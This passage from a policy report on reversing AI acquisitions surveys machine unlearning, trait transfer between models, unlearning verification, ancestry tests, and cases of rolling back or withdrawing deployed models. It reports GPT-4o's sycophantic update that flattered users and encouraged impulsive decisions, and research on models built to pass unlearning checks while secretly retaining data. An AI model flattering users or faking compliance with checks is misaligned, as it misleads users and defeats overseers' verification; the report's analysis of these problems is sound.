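where P(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to question x. The two should agree for every question and answer in the original training data, including the part to be removed. In practice, nobody has the retrained model to compare with, since the purpose of the method is to avoid training it. Researchers train one in their experiments so that they can measure how close a method comes.

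A typical method trains the model to give the unwanted answers less often while continuing to train it on material it should keep. Other methods disrupt the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, when it processes the unwanted material.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether matching a retrained model's answers is enough. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English half. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical, even on Korean text, which is close to perfect success by the standard of approximate unlearning.

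But when the researchers tried to teach both models Korean, the imitating model learned it much faster than the model that had never seen any. The same happened in a second experiment, where they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In both cases, the ability had remained in the weights even though the outputs no longer showed it.

Later work on larger models has had similar results. In TOFU, a widely used test, a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, quickly recovered such facts after three common unlearning methods. The paper's own method resisted recovery better but fell short of retraining. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), models recover facts partly because unlearning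 mostly changes the dominant patterns in their internal representations and leaves weaker ones intact.

A fact can also survive removal because the model can work it out from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) found that models could often infer removed facts from related ones they had kept. For example, a platform might remove the statement that Alder's largest customer is a certain law firm. If the model retains the sizes of all Alder's contracts, it may still name the firm.

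The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most gradient-based methods, a common type, at the lowest of its three levels of forgetting. At that level, the model stops giving the unwanted answers to ordinary questions, but the knowledge may persist in its weights. This suppression can be useful for privacy, where the main concern may be an outsider who can only send questions to a chatbot. After a merger, however, the party that should lose the knowledge is the platform itself, which holds the weights and employs people who can recover the knowledge from them.

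Approximate methods can also damage the rest of the model. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested eleven of them on versions of Llama 3 with up to eight billion weights. They checked whether each method removed the chosen facts, preserved other knowledge, avoided revealing which data someone had asked to delete, and gave the model's owner evidence of the deletion. No method met all four criteria, and in the main comparison ten of the eleven failed to preserve other knowledge well enough.

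Filtering the model's answers improves the scores but would be unsuitable for a merger. The original model drafts each answer, and a filter rejects drafts that seem to depend on the data meant to be deleted. Users no longer see that data, but the platform still runs the model that contains it.

### Training a fresh model after unlearning

Lee and colleagues got better results by adding distillation after unlearning. They first suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary method, then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed one. The new model learned the old one's behavior but mostly did not pick up the suppressed ability. In some tests it resisted attempts to restore that ability almost as well as a model that had never had it.

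Distilling into a completely new model takes nearly as much computing as training one, so the researchers also tried a method that needs less. They partly scrambled the suppressed model's weights and then repaired the damage through distillation. More scrambling made the removal more durable, but the repair then took more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining while using 60% to 80% of the computing.

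A platform could still save a lot of work, because it would not have to find every relevant document. The researchers needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. This could help a platform that had mixed a developer's documents into its own and lost track of them.

The results were weaker in a more realistic test on Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights. Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. Their method made the knowledge harder to restore, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they distilled too little, using text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. No published result in this area involves a model close to the size of a platform's main assistant.

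The method also removes a whole ability, whereas a merger remedy should remove only what the merger added. Korean was easy to separate because the researchers knew all of it came from one half of the data. A platform's assistant would probably have learned to read contracts to some extent without Alder. Removing the whole skill would take away too much, and nobody knows exactly how good the assistant would have been without the merger.

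A deletion order that covers every model developed "in whole or in part" from the developer's material would also cover the new model, because it learned from an affected one. To allow this method, a regulator would have to write an exception and set a test for the new model to pass.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Deleting only the answers about the developer's speciality may leave some of its influence behind. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers, then train a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

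Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that skills can pass between models in the same way as a fondness for cats. They taught a model from the Qwen family to count letters in a string of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. This teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers filtered out anything to do with counting letters or spelling. A fresh copy of the original Qwen model, trained on those answers, reached 59.8%. Accuracy did not improve in a similar experiment that used answers from a model that had not learned to count letters.

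Because the Qwen model could already count letters a little, Dubiński and colleagues also tested an entirely new skill. They trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated mathematical function. They then trained the student on word lists and ordinary answers with all digits removed, yet its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula.

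The student learned this skill only when the researchers also gave it the teacher's probabilities for other possible next words. From the text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function. An outside competitor often sees only a model's text, but a platform that has bought the developer can read all the probabilities.

The transfer is strongest when teacher and student descend from the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this by checking whether a preference for a particular animal passed between small Pythia models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any student in the comparison group did, and the median increase among that 97% was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different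 order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between the Pythia and OLMo families, whereas *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. The two results are compatible, since Tang's team ran many variations and looked for rare successes. Both suggest that a platform would gain little from such transfer if its model is unrelated to the developer's. Transfer matters more if the platform started from the developer's weights or if both companies built on the same open-weight model.

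This may also help explain why distillation after unlearning works. Lee and colleagues started the student from random weights, so it shared no starting point with the model it imitated. A platform that distilled into another copy of the affected model would be more likely to pass on what it meant to remove.

Filtering can fail even between models with different starting weights. In Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on another Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts. Flash acquired several of that model's habits, including doubting that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts that involved dates had almost no effect on this habit, but keeping those prompts and using answers from models outside the Gemini family removed it. The two Gemini models had different starting weights, which the researchers regard as evidence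 against subliminal learning as the cause. They have not identified what transmitted the habit.

Whatever the cause, a regulator should be wary of an order that covers only the developer's answers on certain subjects. The imaginary order against Alder's buyer covered all answers from Alder's models, including those unrelated to contracts.

### Can an inspector prove that the data is gone?

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that examining a model's weights cannot prove that the model has lost what it learned from particular data. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each based on the average correction from a small batch of examples. Different batches can produce almost the same average, so for each step that used forbidden data, a company could in principle find a permitted batch that leads to nearly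 the same weights.

The same model could then have been trained with or without the forbidden data. A training log would not prove which, because the company could replace the forbidden batches in the log with permitted ones and leave the model unchanged. Thudi and colleagues showed that such substitutions were possible for standard models and datasets, within a small error at each step. They conclude that a company can prove only that it followed a particular unlearning procedure, and only if outsiders can check how it did so.

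This does not mean that the platform could have built its model without the developer, because it would find the substitute batches by searching for ones that reproduce steps it knows from using the forbidden data. Falsifying the history of a very large training run would also take a lot of work and probably involve several people. The argument rules out proof from the weights alone, but a regulator can also use witnesses, access logs and direct observation of the retraining.

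Questioning the model is even less reliable. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) created image-recognition systems that responded as if they had unlearned information but still retained it internally. These systems passed output-based checks about 97% of the time. The researchers' own check, which compares the internal representations of the original and supposedly unlearned models, rejected more than 99% of the deceptive systems and judged about 95% to 99% of all cases correctly.

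A regulator could use that approach, but only with the platform's cooperation. It would need to run both models, have a list of the data to be removed and be sure that the platform had supplied the model it actually uses. Zhou and colleagues tested image classifiers, which are much smaller and simpler than a platform's language model. Their check looks for changes in how a model handles the removed data, and such changes are weaker evidence of removal than a failed attempt to recover the knowledge.

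*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, notes that when an institution oversees the process, an independent third party often does the checking. For a merger, this inspector would do best to watch the retraining, examine the model's internals and try to recover what should be gone. If the inspector can recover it, the removal has failed, but even if they can't, a better attempt might still succeed.

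### Tests of ancestry

An inspector may first need to find out which of the platform's models were derived from the developer's. Several tests for this do not rely on the platform's records.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) bases its test on the observation that further training usually changes a model only slightly. The tester gives many varied prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected descendant and a group of unrelated models. If the suspected descendant gives the same output as the parent much more often than the unrelated models do, it probably came from that parent.

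This test could have identified the model that Alder's buyer built from Alder's weights in the first three months. It would be much less useful for the platform's main model, which started from the platform's own weights and took only a tiny share of its training data from Alder, so there is little reason to expect it to resemble Alder's model unusually closely. The test could also mislead an inspector if Alder and the platform had both built on the same open-weight model. Their models would then resemble each other because of that shared origin, and the inspector would need to compare them with other models built on the same one.

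Another test uses the order of the original model's training data. According to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), later training examples partly obscure the effects of earlier ones, so a model's behaviour correlates slightly with the order of its training data. Since the developer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model should show no correlation with that order. The test can work on a model suspected of being derived from the original, or on text that model has produced.

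This gives a stronger basis for an accusation, because a shared subject or similar public training data would not explain a match with one particular random order. But the developer must have kept a record of that order. The trace is also likely to fade as the platform trains the model on more data, and to be even fainter in a new model trained only on the old one's answers.

An inspector with access to the weights may be able to do more. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the changes that training made to a student model's weights to identify traits the student has picked up, without needing the training data. The inspector would need the model from both before and after that training, and a platform might not have kept the earlier version.

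All these tests are better at establishing a link than ruling one out. A clear match could justify a search of the platform's training records or contradict an officer's sworn statement. The lack of a match could mean that the platform never used the developer's model or used it in a way the test cannot detect.

### Methods and ideas

Even exact unlearning would leave a copied method in place. Its definition compares two models produced by the same training procedure, T, one with the developer's data and one without. If the platform's engineers learned from Alder to train on short contracts before long ones, that lesson is part of T. They could destroy every file from Alder, retrain from random weights while an inspector watched, and still benefit from the lesson.

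The other techniques fail for similar reasons. Sharding limits the influence of documents, and approximate unlearning changes how a model responds to chosen material, so neither removes the influence of a training method. Ancestry tests check for a resemblance to the developer's model, but a good training method can improve models that have nothing else in common. If engineers remember which experiments failed, that knowledge may leave no trace in the new model, because it only saves the platform from repeating them.

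In some deals, the platform mostly gains methods and the software around a model. Manus brought Meta a harness but no language model, so there would have been nothing to unlearn unless Meta had trained its own models on Manus's work.

Trade-secret law might let a court forbid the platform from using a specific technique. But the ban would have to cover every future model, because engineers who know a method works can use it again in the next training run.

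## Can a model already in use be withdrawn or rolled back?

Even if a platform can't remove what a model has learned, it can stop using the model. Companies and governments have withdrawn models several times since 2025. The quickest withdrawal took about a day, and the slowest took more than seven months.

Companies have reversed the deployment of a model in three ways. In a rollback, a company replaces the model with an earlier version, so users keep the service but lose the latest changes. In a withdrawal, it ends access to the model, and users have to switch to another or do without. Removing a model from other organisations' systems takes longer, because each organisation has to find out where its software relies on the model, install a substitute and check that everything still works. Meta faced a small version of that task when it stopped its employees from using Manus.

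Rollbacks and withdrawals are quick mainly because most commercial models run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. A user's app sends each question to those servers, so engineers can move every user to another model by redirecting the questions. A rollback also requires a saved copy of the earlier weights and their settings. A model can be withdrawn without a substitute, but people who depend on it then have to stop work, which makes officials less willing to insist on withdrawal.

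| Case | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI returned to the previous version | About 24 hours |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI ended access in ChatGPT, then restored it | Away for a few days |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew both after a US government order | Away for 19 days |
| Claude in US defence systems, 2026 | The Pentagon and its contractors removed it | Just over seven months |

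### GPT-4o: a rollback and a short-lived removal

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, a tendency known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early use for two days and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to a post by chief executive Sam Altman reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

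OpenAI could roll the model back quickly because it still had the previous version and had been running it for the same users a few days earlier. Noticing the problem took longer than fixing it. The company's tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A fault that took a year to appear would be much harder to fix with a rollback, because the last version without it would by then be far behind competing models.

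A rollback also doesn't undo what the model has already done, and some users had presumably acted on bad advice before Monday. OpenAI treated the old version as a stopgap and said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was already testing new fixes.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that they preferred GPT-4o's manner or had built their routines around it. Altman promised the next day that paying subscribers could have it back, and OpenAI restored it within days. Software companies kept their access throughout, because OpenAI had removed the model only from ChatGPT.

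OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after announcing the date about two weeks ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day by then. The technical step was the same as in the August removal, which had failed mainly because users had no warning and many did not accept GPT-5 as a substitute.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export the models or transfer them within a country, including to any foreign person anywhere. The law firm calls it unprecedented for the government to extend export controls to AI models and access to them.

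The order applied to people who were not US nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* notes. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, DW reports.

Users lost the company's two strongest models without notice. The order did not cover older Claude models, so customers could switch to those or to a competitor. Businesses that had built products around Fable 5 had to use something weaker or different for almost three weeks. By 30 June the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. It lifted all the controls that day, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online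 after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic evidently kept the weights. It could hardly have trained replacements in 19 days, and an export control restricts who may receive a technology but does not require its owner to destroy it. The added safeguards may still have made the restored service behave differently from the one Anthropic had switched off.

The government moved almost as fast as the engineers. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order either. Like China's order against Manus, it was quick partly because officials did not have to explain it in advance.

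Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This disrupts users less than a withdrawal, because nobody depends on a model before its general release.

### Seven months to remove Claude from defence systems

The Pentagon's removal of Claude was much slower. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic later built a special version for them, Claude Gov. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts.

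The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. It could not stop at once because the military was using Claude in strikes on Iran that began that same weekend, two sources told CBS News. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military units and contractors 180 days to remove Claude. Her memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, CBS News reported. Units could ask for an exemption for critical work for which "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

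The deadline then slipped from 27 August, six months after Hegseth's announcement, to 2 September under the March memo and 29 September under a nearly identical memo in April, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Each level of the hierarchy also needed time to write its own instructions. The Air Force issued its order on 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, more than four months after the announcement.

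On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Work on Maven, a data platform that the software company Palantir runs for the military, had moved months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. A Korean summary of that report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), puts the delay at about two months, while *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) puts it at more than a month. The shorter figure fits the dates better, since 5 October was 39 days after the original deadline and six days after the revised one.

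Changing the model itself took little of this time. In *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. The slow part was disconnecting Claude from each piece of software separately and getting any replacement through the security reviews required to run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

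Kahn also worried about the users. People who have worked with a model for months know which of its answers to check. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the different ones the new model makes. Counting the systems moved would not reveal this risk.

Contractors also had to find where they were using Claude. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a firm may not know that an application it bought sends text to Claude. Breaking Defense observed that even making an accurate inventory could be complex. A platform that had built an acquired model into its products would face the same search, as would its business customers.

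The substitutes seem to have been good enough. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference more on missing features, such as the ability to build agents, than on the models. Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic.

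Anthropic could not have carried out this removal for the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that neither side disputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the model is running in a national-security system. The company cannot see how the military uses the model, and its ban on certain uses exists only in the contract. It could help with the transition, and chief executive Dario Amodei offered to keep supplying models "at nominal cost" and with engineers' support for as long as necessary (The Washington Times, 2026). So a developer that can switch off a model for the public cannot always do so for its most sensitive customers.

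### The court cases over Claude

Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for the company. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the broad measures against the company were "illegal and baseless". She also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its own AI supplier.

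On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon continue the removal. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

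Judges look unlikely to make agencies and contractors undo much of the removal if the government loses, though Breaking Defense warned in July that they might. If Anthropic wins, it could compete for defence work again, but the Pentagon could keep the replacements it has spent seven months installing. A removal like this can become permanent in practice before any court decides whether it was lawful, much as Grail stayed separate from Illumina after the EU's order turned out to be invalid.

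### The EU's power to recall a model

The United States had to adapt export controls and procurement law to take models out of use, but the EU has a legal power designed for this. Article 93 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for milder measures, such as better safeguards. It may first open a dialogue with the company and can make the company's promises binding.

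The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching new customers. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. Applied to a model, a recall would resemble the Pentagon's removal of Claude more than OpenAI's rollback. Neither definition requires the developer to destroy anything. The power concerns the EU market, so the company could keep offering the model elsewhere.

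Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. The EU's recent amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but did not change the enforcement date. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have asked for any model to be withdrawn or recalled in the four months it has had that power.

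However, a European regulator has used privacy law to get a model withdrawn temporarily. Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. As with Fable 5, the regulator used the loss of access to obtain changes, and users then regained access.

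### Planning a withdrawal in advance

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposed that developers prepare for the discovery of dangerous abilities or behaviour after a model's release, much as computer-security teams prepare for break-ins. A developer could respond by blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, switching off a feature, forbidding particular uses or shutting the model down entirely. The proposed process starts with preparation, followed by monitoring, carrying out the correction and recovery.

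Companies need options short of a full shutdown, which is so costly that they will tend to put it off. OpenAI used one in April 2025, when a change to the system prompt reduced the harm overnight while engineers prepared the rollback. O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to keep control over access to their models and to agree with business customers beforehand that service may be interrupted.

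Developers have adopted parts of this. In a 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to withdraw any model with dangerous abilities that it could not adequately protect the public from, and to replace it with a less capable one. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed in 2025, commits companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its risks are unacceptable. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release and to offer some updates to volunteers first. These changes should reduce how many rollbacks it needs, but they won't make rollbacks easier.

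Developers have made the most progress with ordinary retirements. They publish dates in advance, and Anthropic normally gives business customers at least 60 days' notice. An emergency leaves no time for notice, as Anthropic's customers found in June. Customers can protect themselves only by arranging a second model beforehand, as the Pentagon says it is now doing.

None of these plans was written for mergers, but a platform that has rehearsed replacing its main model would find it harder to convince a judge that it could not comply with an order to do so.

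### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

All of this depends on someone controlling the servers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot switch off their copies and usually does not know who has them. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone replace the old one. O'Brien and colleagues say their proposals do not cover such models, because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

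Developers have little time to withdraw an open-weight model before others copy it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight models, then took the files down within about a day because they had forgotten to test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the models and put copies back online, which the permissive licence allowed.

A government could still reduce the use of such a model by ordering websites to stop distributing its files and cloud companies to stop running it. Most businesses would comply, but the government could do little about copies on private computers or derived models whose makers did not say which model they started from.

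Open weights make some of the four ways of undoing a merger pointless and another easier. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, had published its contract-reading model before the platform bought the company. An order to delete the weights would achieve little, since the platform could download them again, and so could every competitor. A court could forbid the platform to use the model, but its rivals would then have the advantage. Alder's former staff, however, could immediately start a new company with the model, because no buyer could have kept it from them.

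### What the developer keeps

Each developer that withdrew its own model kept the ability to run it, so the model could be brought back. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. The Pentagon's removal of Claude did not reduce Anthropic's ability to run it, which only destroying the weights would have done. According to the California ruling, the government was still discussing the use of Mythos with Anthropic in August, while contractors were searching their systems for Claude.

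After a merger, an order to withdraw a model would therefore affect the platform's sales more than its capability. If Alder's buyer had to take its assistant off the market, law firms would look for another product, and a restored Alder might win some of them back. The company's engineers could still use the withdrawn model to write code, label data and train its successor. A regulator could forbid that too, and the June order came close to doing so when it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But only people inside the company could see whether the engineers had stopped using the model, whereas outsiders can test whether a public service has shut down.

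A rollback would disrupt users less than a withdrawal. The regulator could require the platform to serve the last version of its assistant from before it used Alder's answers, if it had saved one. At three months this would have little effect, because the platform had not yet put Alder's work into its main model. After a year the platform would be offering a much older assistant than its competitors, and it would fall further behind with each model they released. The platform would still have the newer weights and could use them again when the order expired.

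## What would keep a deal reversible?

Deals become hard to undo mostly after closing, when the platform copies files, moves staff and trains new models. A competition authority can limit this with a hold-separate order, which requires the buyer to run the acquired business separately during the review. These orders matter especially in the UK, where the CMA often has to protect a business that the buyer already owns.

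### How a hold-separate order works

The CMA's first order in a case is called an initial enforcement order. According to its *Interim measures in merger investigations* (2025), the CMA normally issues one when it investigates a completed merger. It makes an exception only if the companies clearly cannot integrate during the review or the deal obviously raises no concerns. The companies usually get one working day to comment on a draft, and the order takes effect as soon as the CMA makes it.

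The standard terms in the CMA's *Template Initial Enforcement Order* (2025) require the acquired business to keep its own brand and computer systems and to handle its own customer negotiations. The buyer must leave it enough resources to follow its pre-merger business plan. Neither company may replace its key staff or transfer them to the other without the CMA's consent. Both must take reasonable steps to encourage them to stay.

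The companies may share confidential information, including know-how and intellectual property, only where ordinary business strictly requires it. The CMA expects them to give it only to named people who have signed confidentiality agreements, and to block everyone else's access. For example, the buyer's finance staff may see the acquired company's total past revenue, but not its profit margin on each product. If the CMA prohibits the deal, the buyer must return the information and destroy its copies.

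Companies can ask for exceptions. The CMA has generally let buyers provide payroll, insurance, legal services and credit, and approve unusually large spending. Whoever approves the spending should have no commercial role at the buyer and may not discuss the request with colleagues there. The CMA is unlikely to let the companies combine their sales teams, computer systems or software development. It does not accept that an exception is harmless just because the companies could reverse the integration later, since the buyer may have learned something in the meantime.

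In an in-depth investigation of a completed merger, the CMA usually also requires a monitoring trustee, an independent firm that the buyer pays and the CMA approves. The trustee first reports how far the companies have integrated, then checks whether they are obeying the order. If the acquired company's managers have left, or the buyer pays them partly in its own shares, the CMA may also require a hold-separate manager, who runs the acquired business and reports to the CMA, as happened at Giphy.

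The chief executives of both companies normally sign a statement every two weeks confirming that they have complied. The CMA can fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. Its largest fine so far, £50.5 million against Facebook in 2021, was far below that limit.

The order's main weakness is that it does not require companies to reverse anything they finished before it began. The CMA can issue a separate order for that. After Tobii, a maker of communication aids for disabled people, bought its rival Smartbox in 2018, the CMA made Smartbox restart development projects and resume supplying products it had dropped. In other cases it has made buyers destroy confidential information or leave it with a third party, such as a law firm, though an employee who has read a customer list may still remember the names.

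Having the order ready before closing is safer. When PayPal bought the payments company iZettle in 2018, the CMA issued its order the day before the deal closed, and it took effect at closing. An authority can do this only if it knows about the deal in advance.

### What an order would have to add for AI

The template does not mention model weights, training data or model outputs. Its ban on passing on intellectual property and confidential information would probably cover the first two. Outputs are less clear, because a platform could buy them through an ordinary customer account. An order for a developer like Alder could settle these points in advance:

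| Subject | Standard UK term | Possible addition for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No passing on of intellectual property | The platform may not copy, run, merge or further train the developer's models |
| Training and user data | No passing on of confidential information | The platform may not train on either, even if a user has accounts with both companies |
| Outputs | No specific rule | The platform may not train on the developer's outputs, however it obtained them |
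| Staff | No transfers of key staff | The ban covers all researchers and engineers, and shared projects as well as formal transfers |
| Computing | Enough resources for the pre-merger plan | The developer keeps enough computing power to train its next model |

The staff term needs to be wider because the CMA's definition of key staff focuses on senior managers, although it also covers people crucial to a company's ability to compete. In a small AI laboratory, those people could include a junior researcher who knows why a training run failed. A ban on staff transfers also achieves little if the same researcher joins the platform's planning meetings every week.

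If Alder's weights are stored in the platform's own data centre, the order would also need to bar the platform's engineers from Alder's account and let the monitoring trustee inspect the access logs. The trustee would need technical staff who could tell a routine backup from a copy made for training.

The order should also limit how the platform's employees use the developer's product. A ban on internal use would prevent the kind of learning that Meta's staff could do with Manus, but the developer would lose the platform as a customer. If the platform was already a large customer before the deal, the order could let it keep using the product on the old terms.

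If these rules applied from closing, Alder would still have its own team, customers and models a year later, and the platform's assistant would contain nothing from Alder. Some staff would have resigned, since an order can't prevent people from leaving.

The two businesses are harder to keep separate in a licence-and-hire deal because closing it transfers the files and the people at the same time. The CMA normally lets a merger close during the first stage of its review. Under its guidance, though, it may step in if closing would cause the loss of key staff, which it considers more likely when a buyer acquires assets than when it acquires a working company. For a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, the CMA would have had to act before the engineers changed employers.

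### Other ways to prepare

An authority cannot keep the businesses in a deal separate if it does not know about the deal. Kwoka and Valletti propose lower thresholds for scrutiny, especially for platforms that buy many companies, and more resources for the agencies. For AI, the most helpful change would be a duty to report hiring and licensing deals, which current US rules often do not cover.

Some authorities can already call in deals that fall below the normal thresholds, as Italy did with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. France's competition authority has consulted on a similar power. ICLE, an American law and economics research group, objects that there is little evidence that mergers systematically harm consumers. It also argues that nobody has found a way to catch harmful unreviewed mergers without high administrative costs and many mistaken interventions.

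The UK government wants to make the CMA's existing power more predictable, which would narrow it. It opened a consultation on 20 January 2026, according to Ashurst's *Government consults on reforming UK competition regime*. The law firm Weil's *UK government sets out CMA reform agenda* explains that, under the proposal, the CMA could measure a company's share of supply only by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers. At present it can use any criterion. In the Inflection case it used visits to chatbots. Under the new rules, it would have to present those visits as a measure of quantity. The CMA told the government that more sweeping changes were unnecessary.

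Three further measures would make a later separation easier, and they could all start before closing:

- **A saved copy.** The developer would leave its weights, code, training data and test results with an independent custodian. If the authority later undid the deal, the developer would have a working starting point, and inspectors would have an exact version to compare with the platform's models.
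- **Records of origin.** For every new model, the platform would record which datasets and earlier models went into it, including any model whose outputs it used. These records would matter because tests of ancestry can reveal a link between two models but rarely rule one out.
- **Terms for staff to return.** The platform would promise in advance that, if the deal were undone, employees could go back to the developer without losing unvested shares or breaking a non-compete agreement.

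These measures extend existing practice. Software customers often have a third party hold a supplier's source code in case the supplier fails. The CMA already asks some hold-separate managers to promise to transfer with the business if the buyer has to sell it. But no competition authority appears to require any of the three as a routine condition of closing an AI deal.

| Measure | Already in law | Only proposed or possible |
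|---|---|---|
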